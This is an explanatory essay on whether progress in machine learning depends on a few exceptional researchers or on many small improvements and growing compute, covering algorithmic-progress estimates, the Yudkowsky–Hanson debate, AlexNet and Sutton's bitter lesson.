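# Does machine learning progress depend on rare individual insight?

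## What it would mean for machine learning to depend on a few people

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its best-known products are large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text from enormous collections of writing and can then answer questions, write code and solve mathematical problems. The field has advanced very fast since about 2012, and people who work in it or study it disagree about why. Some think it would be far more primitive without the insights of a few exceptional researchers. Others think it advanced through modest improvements by thousands of competent people, while companies bought ever more computing power, and that hardly any individual was essential.

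### What makes a model better

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the function and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts that text. Developers can reduce the loss by using more compute, supplying more or better data, or improving the algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model or run experiments, counted in elementary operations (FLOP). Algorithms here cover the model's internal design (its architecture), the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and the many settings of a training run.

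Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to real training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the loss that no model can get below on that text, and the remaining letters are constants. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a larger model or more text requires more compute. The formula treats better methods as multipliers on N and D, so a model that uses the methods of 2023 performs as though it had more parameters and more text than it does. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models and estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly five to fourteen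 months.

Algorithmic progress usually means better methods that reach the same model performance with less compute. Most estimates include better data among these methods, because the statistics cannot separate cleaner text from better use of the same text. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes much of the measured saving to data and calls "algorithmic" a bit of a misnomer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two by training small models on combinations of model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest budget, newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn against reading this as a measure of the value of model research, much of which went into making very large training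 runs possible, a gain that does not show up as a saving in small experiments. The split still bears on how much insight progress takes. Patel and Han report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt that many of the historical data improvements look like things one could find by training on different text and comparing the results.

### Putting a size on an idea

Researchers need a common unit to compare a better architecture with a better text collection. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for a given performance. Researchers can calculate it by comparing two models that use the same compute C, one with the new method and one without, and estimating the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to match the new method's higher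 score. The gain is C′/C, so a new method has a gain of 5 if the old one would have needed five times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues caution that such a method is not necessarily as useful as five times the compute, because a method like teaching a model to use a calculator helps with sums and little else, whereas extra compute tends to help across tasks.

A single number also can't show how a method's advantage changes with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For many methods f is close to constant, but for a scale-dependent innovation it rises, so the method's advantage grows with compute. In the paper's experiments, the older LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, the 2017 architecture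 behind today's language models, to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Efficiency gains multiply, so it is hard to say how much of the total one idea contributed. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed performance falls a hundredfold over some years. One idea cut it by a factor of 10, and ten smaller ideas each cut it by a factor of 1.26, which together also makes a factor of about 10. The ten small ideas therefore match the big one, but subtracting gives a different answer depending on which came first. If training took 100 units of compute at the start and the big idea came first, it saved 90 units and the small ideas together saved 9. If the small ideas came first, they saved the 90.

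The log share removes the dependence on order. An idea's log share is the logarithm of its own multiplicative gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain, so the shares add up to one. The big idea's share is log 10 / log 100, or one half. Each small idea gets about 5 per cent, and the ten together get the other half. Both camps can describe this history truthfully, because one idea in eleven supplied half the progress and ideas too small for anyone to remember supplied the rest.

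The same arithmetic can divide credit between better methods and more compute. Ho and colleagues extrapolate that from 2014 to 2023 better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. On a log scale, compute accounts for nearly 60% of the combined gain, though they call the extrapolation naive.

Log shares have two weaknesses. First, they change with scale. If the tenfold idea in the example saves only a factor of 2 for someone who trains small models, the total gain drops to 20 and the idea's share falls from 50 per cent to about 23. Second, they add up properly only if the gains multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined their individually tested improvements, they got a joint gain of about 8, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts nearly 22. Some of the improvements evidently overlapped. Partly for such reasons,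 published estimates of a real idea's share vary a good deal, even for the Transformer.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who holds that machine learning depends on a few people may mean any of these:

- A few ideas account for most of the gains.
- A few people had those ideas.
- Without those people, progress would have been much slower.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Ten large ideas might come from ten unrelated people who never had another. Conversely, one hard-working engineer might find eight of the ten 1.26x improvements above and so contribute 40 per cent of the whole gain without a single big idea.

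The slide to "much slower without them" causes the most trouble. In an invented case, Ana, at one laboratory, devises the tenfold idea and publishes it in March. Her idea accounts for half of the field's log gain. But Ben, at a rival laboratory, has been working on the same problem for a year and gets his own version running in July. Without Ana, the field would get its tenfold saving four months late. Later work that builds on it would also slip by about four months, and the difference would be hard to see on a graph of a decade's progress. If Ben did not exist and the next person to find the idea would have needed six years, the field would have depended on Ana, even though she and her idea were the same.

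The two versions differ in replaceability, which is how soon someone else would have made a contribution if its author had not. Ana and Ben are also a case of multiple discovery, in which two or more people reach the same idea independently at about the same time. In a blog post on credit in deep learning, the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers gives an extreme example of a replaceable contribution. He imagines a genius who writes down every possible idea, locks the notes away and dies. Humanity rediscovers everything over the following ages, and someone opens the locker just before humanity ends. Dettmers grants that she had all the ideas first but puts her impact at almost zero. He also argues that explaining an idea and making it work deserve as much credit as having it, so a field could depend on someone who never had an original idea.

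In the story of Ana and Ben, Ben may be as rare as Ana. If only twenty people in the world could have found the idea, losing one of them would barely slow the field, while losing all twenty might delay it by years. A field can therefore depend on a small group without depending on any one member. A rival who catches up after a discovery is also weaker evidence that the discoverer was replaceable than a rival who had already found the idea. Epoch AI discusses how the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to draw close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute. But DeepSeek's researchers knew that o1 worked, and Epoch AI allows that they may have trained partly on the outputs of existing models. How quickly others copy a method is weak evidence of how long they would have taken to think of it.

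Whether a Ben exists depends partly on how unequal researchers are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few cases account for much of the total. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests, in *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), describing such a distribution by the share that the top 10 or top 1 per cent produce. In many ordinary jobs, the top tenth produce about a quarter of the output. At the other extreme, in a sample of start-ups from the investor Y Combinator, about 1 per cent of founders held 80 per cent of the equity. A heavy tail in past results does not prove a heavy tail in ability, since lottery winnings are also heavy-tailed even though every ticket has the same chance.

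Much of the argument about unequal researchers concerns research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of this skill in AI systems, distinguishes it from implementation (writing code, fixing it and running experiments) and counts drawing conclusions from results as part of taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026), another such test, divides taste into a slightly different list of skills, starting with choosing what to read. People acquire taste slowly. The essay *My research process* attributes this to scarce feedback, because an experiment may give a result within hours or days, but it can take months to learn whether the idea behind it was any good.

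The depth of a field also matters, meaning how much cumulative specialised knowledge a person needs before contributing at the frontier. In a shallow field, a bright newcomer can be useful within a year or so, and many people could find the next idea. In a deep field, the few who have learned enough may be the only people who could find it.

### Why the answer matters

Employers have to decide how much to spend on finding and keeping particular people. 80,000 Hours argues that an organisation should invest heavily in advertising and selection when output is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, and that selection matters less when output is thinner-tailed or mostly luck. But a researcher can be very valuable to a company even if the field could replace her. Ana's four-month lead barely alters the history of machine learning, yet it could be worth a lot of money to her employer. High pay for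 star researchers is therefore poor evidence that the field would stall without them.

Public funders face a related choice. If progress depends on a few irreplaceable people, it makes sense to find them early and support them generously. If the big ideas are few but several groups are close to each one, it makes more sense to back a promising area than a person. If progress comes mostly from small improvements and compute, it makes more sense to spread grants widely or buy machines. Grant records alone can't settle which of these is true. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) reports a median of 8 awards and a maximum of 79 among 1,323 American computer scientists with National Science Foundation grants. That distribution has a heavy tail, but it measures success in winning grants, not insight. Across the competitions studied,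 the tail grew thinner when the rules became less selective, so some of the inequality comes from the rules.

The stakes are probably largest for AI systems that do research themselves. Companies already report that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, do a large amount of their research and development work, and implementation is the part that agents find easiest to take over. How much faster research would go then depends on whom the agents can match. Picture a laboratory of 100 researchers who together produce 100 units of progress a year, and add 900 AI copies. If all the researchers are equally productive and the AI matches them, output rises tenfold. Suppose instead that five people produce 80 of the units and the other 95 share the remaining 20. Copies that match one of the 95 bring the total to about 290 units, not quite a threefold rise. Copies that match one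 of the five bring it to 14,500. (In the unequal laboratory "the average researcher" is a slippery phrase: the mean is one unit a year, and nobody there produces that.)

The sum is too simple because it adds up researchers' outputs, when in practice researchers compete for the same computers. *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research taste, cites a claim from the 2025 forecast *AI 2027* that, because hardware and waiting time limit how many experiments anyone can run, AI research would soon hit sharply diminishing returns without better choice of experiments. On that view, someone better at choosing experiments would add far more than a thousand extra people to carry them out. Epoch AI raises a different obstacle. If most of the measured gains came from a handful of scale-dependent innovations, then part of the progress credited to research effort came from larger training runs, and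 better researchers, human or artificial, could not reproduce it without more compute.

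## The case that a few exceptional researchers set the pace

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that building a mind is a job for a small number of very able people. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008) he assessed the people then attempting it, whom he had met at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can. He was struck by how "ordinary" they were. He put them a little above the average AI scientist and well below John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, or Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research.

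Yudkowsky explained this by selection. In the early days, he argued, someone like McCarthy would take on the whole problem of AGI because nobody knew it was hard. By 2008, people of that calibre could see the difficulty and worked on something else, so AGI attracted people who could not see it. He therefore didn't panic when another project promised general intelligence in five years. He added that a breakthrough might bring "Norvig-class minds" back, so the researchers of 2008 were a poor guide to who would work on AGI later.

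This is weak evidence. Yudkowsky explicitly ranked people by how they talk rather than by what they had achieved, and he held that only someone of sufficient ability can see the difference, so a reader who disagrees has no way to check. He also conceded in 2008 that AI might arrive without exceptional people. He thought the "mob" of ordinary researchers could learn from one another's partial successes, accumulate tricks and perhaps produce an AI much as natural selection produced human intelligence, with about as little control over the result.

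### A few missing insights

Yudkowsky made a bolder claim in June 2011, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street. They debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own design, would quickly control far more of the new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs (Hanson, 2011, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*). Yudkowsky said they would. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he pictured a "brain in a box in a basement", where a small team finds some deep insights, combines them with the rest of the world's published work, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

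The argument depends on how many major insights AI still needs. Yudkowsky guessed about ten more the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and admitted that the guess was intuitive. Large organisations have the advantage when work divides into thousands of pieces that they can assign to different people, but with only ten pieces left, most of those people would have little to do. A small team would also lose little by working alone, since it could read everyone else's results and keep its own secret, which Yudkowsky said was his institute's plan. He argued that AI was not a problem to "throw warm bodies" or computers at, and that it needed bright enough researchers, brought together and freed from having to justify a grant every two years.

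*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky's view that science in general also "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. He argues that the world changed no faster from 1970 to 2010 than in the previous forty years, despite a vastly larger scientific workforce. The post's counterargument is that problems get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, so a growing workforce may be keeping progress steady. Even if Yudkowsky is right about numbers, that wouldn't show that a few geniuses set the pace. One of his own explanations is that discoveries have to come in sequence, each depending on the one before, which might make progress hard for anyone to speed up.

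Events since then have supported about half of the 2011 picture. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky said he was surprised by how little architectural complexity systems needed to generalise, and by how fast those systems improve with more compute. The simplicity fits his belief that only a few insights were missing, but the gains from compute are the "warm computers" he had ruled out.

### AlphaGo Zero

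In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Its single neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure looked ahead from those suggestions and usually found better moves, and training pushed the network towards the moves the search selected. By repeating this in games against itself, the program went from random to superhuman play in three days. The original AlphaGo had learned partly from expert games.

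Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate over whether AI will undergo a very fast intelligence explosion ("foom"). DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and produced a stronger player. Within about two years, computer Go had gone from posing no threat to professionals to being far better than any human. One laboratory had also pulled well ahead of the others, which he thought should not happen if progress depends on components that many companies develop separately.

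The dispute is about lumpiness, Hanson's word for the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. Hanson argued that one big AI result, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how such events are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. After an earlier version of AlphaGo, Hanson had also pointed out that a Go program has a narrow range of abilities, like an ordinary software product, and that small teams often make large gains on a single product.

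Suppose, using invented numbers, that a jump like AlphaGo Zero comes in 30 per cent of years on Yudkowsky's view and 10 per cent on Hanson's. A year with a jump then favours Yudkowsky by three to one, so Hanson's analogy is a little too dismissive. But quiet years are evidence too. Each one favours Hanson by nine to seven, so four or five of them cancel a jump. The language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 are one candidate for a second jump. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of them, since a simple, standard architecture and a great deal of compute beat many specialised programs.

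These cases tell us less about the importance of individual researchers than about jumps in progress. Yudkowsky suggested that nobody else could simply build AlphaGo Zero either because Google had its own chips for running neural networks, which others generally couldn't get, or because DeepMind had a "silo of expertise" in making existing ideas work. The first explanation is about compute. The second is about rare skill, but a whole laboratory held that skill, and it may not have depended on any one person.

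### Choosing experiments when compute is scarce

Another argument is that researchers who choose better experiments make more progress with the same compute. A laboratory has compute for only a limited number of large experiments, and small ones can mislead because an innovation whose benefits depend on scale may show little advantage in them. Most experiments also fail to improve anything. A laboratory's progress therefore depends heavily on the share of its experiments that yield useful information.

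Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they find the same two insights and the laboratory can still run only ten experiments. The superstar may also need fewer experiments by combining many untested changes in a single training run, which researchers call a yolo run. Most people would have to test the changes one by one.

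An advantage of three insights to two per round compounds. If each insight cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.26, then after four rounds the superstar's laboratory has cut it by a factor of about 16 and the other laboratory by about 6. The other laboratory reaches 16 after six rounds, so in this example progress takes 50% longer without the superstar.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that more people cannot replace a better one. This is true if the extra people only propose more experiments, but they could also check one another's choices. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a very good researcher approves 45 per cent of the good ideas and 20 per cent of the bad ones. A fifth of the ideas she approves are good, which matches Epoch AI's two in ten. If a colleague of equal ability makes unrelated mistakes, 36 per cent of the ideas they both approve are good, and the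 pair beat the superstar. A second opinion adds much less if the colleague learned from the same people and trusts the same papers, as Epoch AI's example assumes. Epoch AI also cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which each extra researcher of the same quality adds exponentially less, and notes that the model leaves out coordination and differences between people.

The argument also doesn't show that the gap in ability is large. Epoch AI stresses that a slight edge can be worth a lot of money when a single model serves a billion users. Leading researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rival laboratories haven't run, so some of what looks like taste may be memory of those results. A researcher with that knowledge is hard to replace until the rivals run the experiments or hire a colleague who saw the results.

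### What researchers in the laboratories say

This account fits Jason Wei's description of the job in *AI research is a max-performance domain*. Wei, a language-model researcher who has worked at Google and OpenAI, says that the best five works of a career matter, not the average, and that a researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed with one seminal work every few years. He says he knows a top researcher who probably wouldn't pass a basic coding interview.

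If only the best work counts, though, luck can look like exceptional ability. Suppose 100 equally able researchers each have a 5 per cent chance of producing a seminal work in any year. After ten years, about 60 of them will have none, about 31 will have one and about 9 will have two or more. Those nine will hold more than a third of all the successes, and people will study their habits, while few will remember the 60 whose bets were just as good. Wei himself warns against role models, since an admirer can't tell which of a star's habits were useful, and he thinks interviews are especially bad at finding good researchers.

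In *Practicing AI research*, Wei says that working closely with a very successful researcher forced him to develop his own research taste, because such people aren't interested in incremental ideas. His experience suggests that taste is more than luck, but also that it is somewhat less scarce than it might seem, since a top researcher can pass part of it on.

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, has made the best-known recent case that ideas matter again. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he described an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025. He said companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment. They could buy more compute and data and know that the model would improve, whereas money spent on research might not lead to any new ideas. He now doubts that another hundredfold increase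 in scale would transform everything, so "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

Sutskever's remark is about ideas and barely addresses how many people can have them. He does believe in unusual talent. He recalled a fellow student with an "it" factor, the sort who does very well after 100 hours of practice while someone else needs 10,000, but he was explaining why AI models generalise badly. Two years earlier, in Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he had said that improvement in many areas would keep progress robust, which sounds closer to the opposing view. He also has a stake in the matter, since he presents his new company, which has raised $3 billion according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), as an "age of research" company. He later clarified that current methods will go on improving but "something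 important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Continued gains since then don't refute that claim, and it's hard to say what evidence would.

### The people who stayed with neural networks

People who believe that exceptional researchers set the pace most often cite the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs, which began Sutskever's age of research. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had popularised backpropagation, still the standard way to work out how to adjust a neural network's parameters. Interest in neural networks rose and then faded, and by the early 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred methods such as support vector machines, which had tidier mathematics and worked better on the data of the time. Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal were among the few who kept groups working on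 neural networks. Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, entered the 2012 contest with a network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

On this account, good judgement was scarce, and a few researchers held to theirs for decades while able colleagues disagreed. If those few had given up too, hardly anyone would have been ready to use the new data and hardware when they arrived.

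The story of Hinton's persistence leaves out everyone who was just as stubborn about something else. McCarthy, Yudkowsky's own model of a formidable mind, tried to build general intelligence and, by Yudkowsky's account, realised "with regret" that he couldn't. To know how rare Hinton's judgement was, a historian would have to list the unfashionable methods of 1995 and count the able people who stayed with each. People also tend to simplify such stories afterwards. The *Lone Genius Bias* post cites the philosopher Saul Kripke's remark that he often met people who thought Einstein had invented the atom bomb, which more than 100,000 people worked to build in the Manhattan Project.

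Hardware also had a lot to do with the timing. In a 2021 discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman said AlexNet marked the move of neural networks onto GPUs, chips designed for video games that happen to suit this kind of calculation. He called it an unusually friendly stretch of the path of technology. On that reading, a few researchers kept working on neural networks until cheap computing made the method work.

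Persistence may matter most in areas where few people work. In a late 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress, Yudkowsky gave EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from far less play than its predecessors, as another example of a sudden jump. Christiano was barely surprised. He guessed that the record had already been improving by a factor of two to four a year, and he thought that simply combining two earlier methods would have beaten it, but few people had tried. He expects big surprises from small groups to become rarer as more people and money enter an area, and said he would bet every time against outsiders overtaking the large laboratories on something economically important.

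Yudkowsky replied that the work leading to AGI might come from a neglected area. He compared it to the Wright brothers' aeroplane: "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew." Ajeya Cotra, another participant in the 2021 discussions, answered that the first flight did not immediately change the travel industry. She added that large jumps tend to come in things few people are trying to improve, like height flown, and seldom in things many people are, like cost per mile. Neural networks before 2012 were much closer to the Wright brothers' situation, and a few stubborn researchers could matter enormously. Language models now draw far more people and money than they did even in 2021, so by Christiano's reasoning each individual should matter less, unless the "something important" that Sutskever thinks is missing is in an area most researchers have ignored.

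## The case that many small contributions and more computing power set the pace

People who doubt that a few exceptional researchers set the pace tend to credit either the combined effect of thousands of small improvements or cheaper computing power, which allowed methods to work that had needed more calculation than anyone could afford. Many people credit both, but the two explanations can conflict. If computing power accounts for most of the progress, the small improvements may matter as little as rare individual insight.

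### Small steps

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2011 debate, is the best-known advocate of the view that progress comes from many small contributions. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small innovations, and that computer science and AI have followed the same pattern so far. He allows for exceptions such as nuclear weapons.

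In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson gave the example of locomotives. The speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotive has not risen perfectly smoothly since about 1800, but the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total rise. He thinks this is because a big insight usually needs many small, matching insights before it works well, so its benefits arrive gradually. A new model architecture, for instance, may need different settings, software and data before it beats the old one.

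Hanson was asking whether one AI project could leap far ahead of the rest, not whether the field needs particular people. The two questions are connected, because if every step is small, a person who takes one step adds little directly. That person can still matter if later steps depend on that one, as they often do. Suppose the first working locomotive supplied a tenth of the gain in speed since 1800 and thousands of refinements supplied the rest. Without its inventor, the refinements would have had to wait until somebody else built a locomotive.

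Hanson also told AI Impacts that intelligence consists largely of many tools, each only partly general, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Both opinions now look much weaker, because language models acquired a wide range of abilities from one fairly simple design and a great deal of text. In his May 2022 blog post *Foom Update*, Hanson acknowledged that the new systems did impressively well on many tasks with simple architectures, and that the choice of architecture seemed to matter a lot, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. He added that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best. That small gap is better evidence for his side, although rivals may stay close by copying, as with DeepSeek and o1.

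Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) lists three things he considers rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together in one case in a thousand. A reader objected that the first two seem to go together. If every broad advance were also lumpy, the chance would rise to one in a hundred.

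### Large teams

*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* argues that people who expect a few geniuses to build AI are making a common mistake about how science works. Our ancestors lived in small bands, where one person often did produce a major achievement, so we may be prone to credit individuals with the work of large groups. Popular accounts of Thomas Edison, for example, focus on the man, but some historians consider his main innovation to be Menlo Park, the laboratory where many other people worked for him.

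The post also notes that Nobel committees share prizes more often than they did a century ago, and that single-author scientific papers have almost vanished. The physics prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists who had predicted the particle decades earlier, although confirming that it existed took a very large number of experimenters.

These facts show that modern science needs many people, but not that they are interchangeable. A laboratory may need forty people to run an experiment and one to see that it is worth running. The author also concedes Yudkowsky's point that research probably gains less from extra people than from extra time, since doubling the number of researchers rarely solves a problem twice as fast.

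### Crowded fields

Christiano expects fewer large jumps as more people work in an area. When a goal is obviously valuable, many people work towards it and quickly use up the easy gains, so whatever one team finds next puts it only slightly ahead of the others. Where few people work, the easy gains are still available, and a capable, well-funded team that enters the area can make several years' worth of gains at once.

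In his account, Go programs had improved fairly steadily for decades with very little investment. Using DeepMind's own ratings, he estimated that its strongest program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. The earlier trend had been about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five. After considering corrections for faster hardware and inflated ratings, he made a best guess that DeepMind had reached that level roughly ten years early. He grants that this is a big jump, but he thinks such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters an area previously left to individual programmers.

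An individual team matters less to the pace of progress when more teams are pursuing the same idea. Suppose a team working alone would take ten years on average to find some idea. Two equally good teams working independently would take five years on average, and fifty would take about ten weeks. Losing one of two teams would delay the idea by five years on average, while losing one of fifty would delay it by about a day and a half.

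The calculation holds only if all fifty teams are looking in the right place. If 49 of them are refining the popular method and the idea lies elsewhere, the expected wait goes back to ten years, and the field depends on the one team that is looking there.

Christiano's critics make the related objection that his prediction depends on where he draws the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any sudden success, an observer can say that few people were working on that exact problem. Christiano replies that abrupt advances of this kind make up a very small share of technological progress, however you measure it. He also expects new technologies to start out worse than old ones, so people will notice a new technology in an area they care about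 and invest in it well before it takes the lead.

The critics also suggest that Christiano has cause and effect partly reversed. Progress may be smooth in crowded areas because people go where modest, profitable improvements are easy to find. If so, the thousands of people now improving language models are evidence of what progress is like today, but not strong evidence that the next important method will come from a crowded area.

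Christiano is probably right about most years in a popular area. His argument is weaker for the occasional year when the field changes direction, and people who think progress depends on exceptional researchers care most about those years.

### AlexNet as final assembly

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, attributes AlexNet to the work of many people, with Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton doing the "final assembly". By his account, Yann LeCun in 1989 would have recognised both the network's architecture and its training procedure. Nearly everything around the network had changed since then. Engineers had made chips faster and cheaper and hard drives bigger. Others had developed GPUs and the software for programming them. The ImageNet project used Google's image search for a first guess at the labels for its photographs, and workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online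 marketplace for small tasks, corrected them.

Karpathy calls these contributions the "dark matter" of progress, because histories of invention leave them out. He finds it hard to name any single thing that anyone could have done to make AlexNet happen ten years earlier. James Watt's steam engine also depended on someone else's contribution. It worked poorly until John Wilkinson, who had developed a better way to bore cannon, used his method to make accurate cylinders for it.

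Small contributions can still produce a sudden result. A reader of Hanson's blog gave the first nuclear bomb as an example. None of the many improvements that led to it increased the largest explosion anyone could produce until someone combined them, and the yield went from zero to 22 kilotons. In such a case, whoever combines the parts can matter a great deal, even if other people made all of them.

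In 2012 the parts were available to almost everyone. The contestants all had the same photographs, and any of them could have bought GPUs, yet AlexNet beat the runner-up by a wide margin. The work of thousands of engineers explains why the breakthrough came in 2012 and not in 1992, but not why so few of the people who could have assembled the parts had tried. Karpathy's account doesn't settle whether another group would have managed it a year or two later.

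His engineers also mostly worked outside machine learning. If chip designers set the pace, Hinton matters less, but so does the average machine learning researcher.

### Shared data, shared code and public tests

Thousands of small improvements add up only if people can tell which ones work and reuse them. Machine learning makes both unusually easy. Its researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are public sets of test examples with a fixed scoring rule. Many also release their code, so rivals can run a successful method soon after it appears and try to improve it. The statistician David Donoho calls this combination of shared data, shared code and open contests "frictionless reproducibility", and credits it with much of the recent rapid progress in data-driven fields.

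Benchmarks make small gains visible. On a test of 10,000 images, a method that raises accuracy from 70 to 72 per cent gets 200 more images right. That is more than luck would normally explain, and an unknown student can prove it as well as a professor can. Reviewers are much less reliable. In 2014 the organisers of the field's leading conference had two committees judge the same tenth of the submissions separately, and each committee rejected 57 per cent of the papers that the other had accepted. Random decisions would have produced a figure of about 78 per cent.

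The field did not always work this way. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the change through interviews, archives and publication analysis. From the 1950s to the late 1980s, governments gave large grants with little oversight to AI researchers, who split into rival camps that could not agree on what counted as progress. When the results disappointed, funding shrank. The American government then pushed the field towards measurable tasks of military and commercial interest, and researchers began to compete on predictive accuracy alone, setting aside qualities such as theoretical elegance or how well a result could be explained.

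Koch and Peterson argue that the most dramatic progress came after this change and largely because of it. Benchmarks gave researchers clear roles, let the field absorb new talent quickly and showed funders what they were getting. They also think deep learning (the use of large, many-layered neural networks) took over because it benefited more than its rivals from big datasets and faster computers, rather than because of any major intellectual advance. On this account, ordinary researchers could contribute a great deal because they knew exactly what to improve.

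Benchmarks also encouraged conformity. They compare methods as they are now, and a new approach usually starts out worse than a mature one, so researchers who need a good score this year have reason to copy the current leader and change one thing. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture", after the farming of a single crop, which can be very productive but leaves few alternatives.

Still, the field switched to neural networks because of a benchmark result. Hinton's group did not have to persuade sceptics by argument, because everyone could see the ImageNet scores. Benchmarks may well speed up a change of direction once the new method is ahead. Before that, they tend to discourage the people working on it, so the field needs a few researchers who are willing to get poor scores for years.

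The system also works best when experiments are cheap. For a long time, a competent researcher with modest equipment could find improvements in image recognition by tinkering. Progress in language models has depended more on scale, which fewer people can afford, and Koch and Peterson expect universities to rely increasingly on industry for large models. Leading laboratories also keep many of their results private. The case for breadth therefore fits image recognition in the 2010s better than it fits the largest language models today.

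### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for the importance of computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that make good use of computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin".

He reasons that over the few years of a research project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of compute, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Suppose expert knowledge makes a program as good as a general method with ten times the compute, and that compute per dollar doubles every two years. If the general method improves with compute and the expert program doesn't, the expert program loses its advantage in less than seven years.

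Sutton's clearest example is chess. The methods that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of most computer chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. He sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about subjects like space and objects, and build in only general methods that can discover such ideas.

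The bitter lesson applies to ordinary researchers as well as brilliant ones. Many of the chess specialists whose methods lost to search had spent years making the kind of small improvements that, on the breadth view, drive progress. Small contributions last only if they improve a method that keeps benefiting from more computing power.

Sutton picks his examples in hindsight, which makes the pattern look cleaner than it probably was. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a later review of 20 years of papers from a major computer vision conference, which found strong agreement with his principles. But that agreement may partly reflect what researchers chose to work on rather than what worked. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong accepts that scale keeps winning but asks on which problems, since different tools might win on others.

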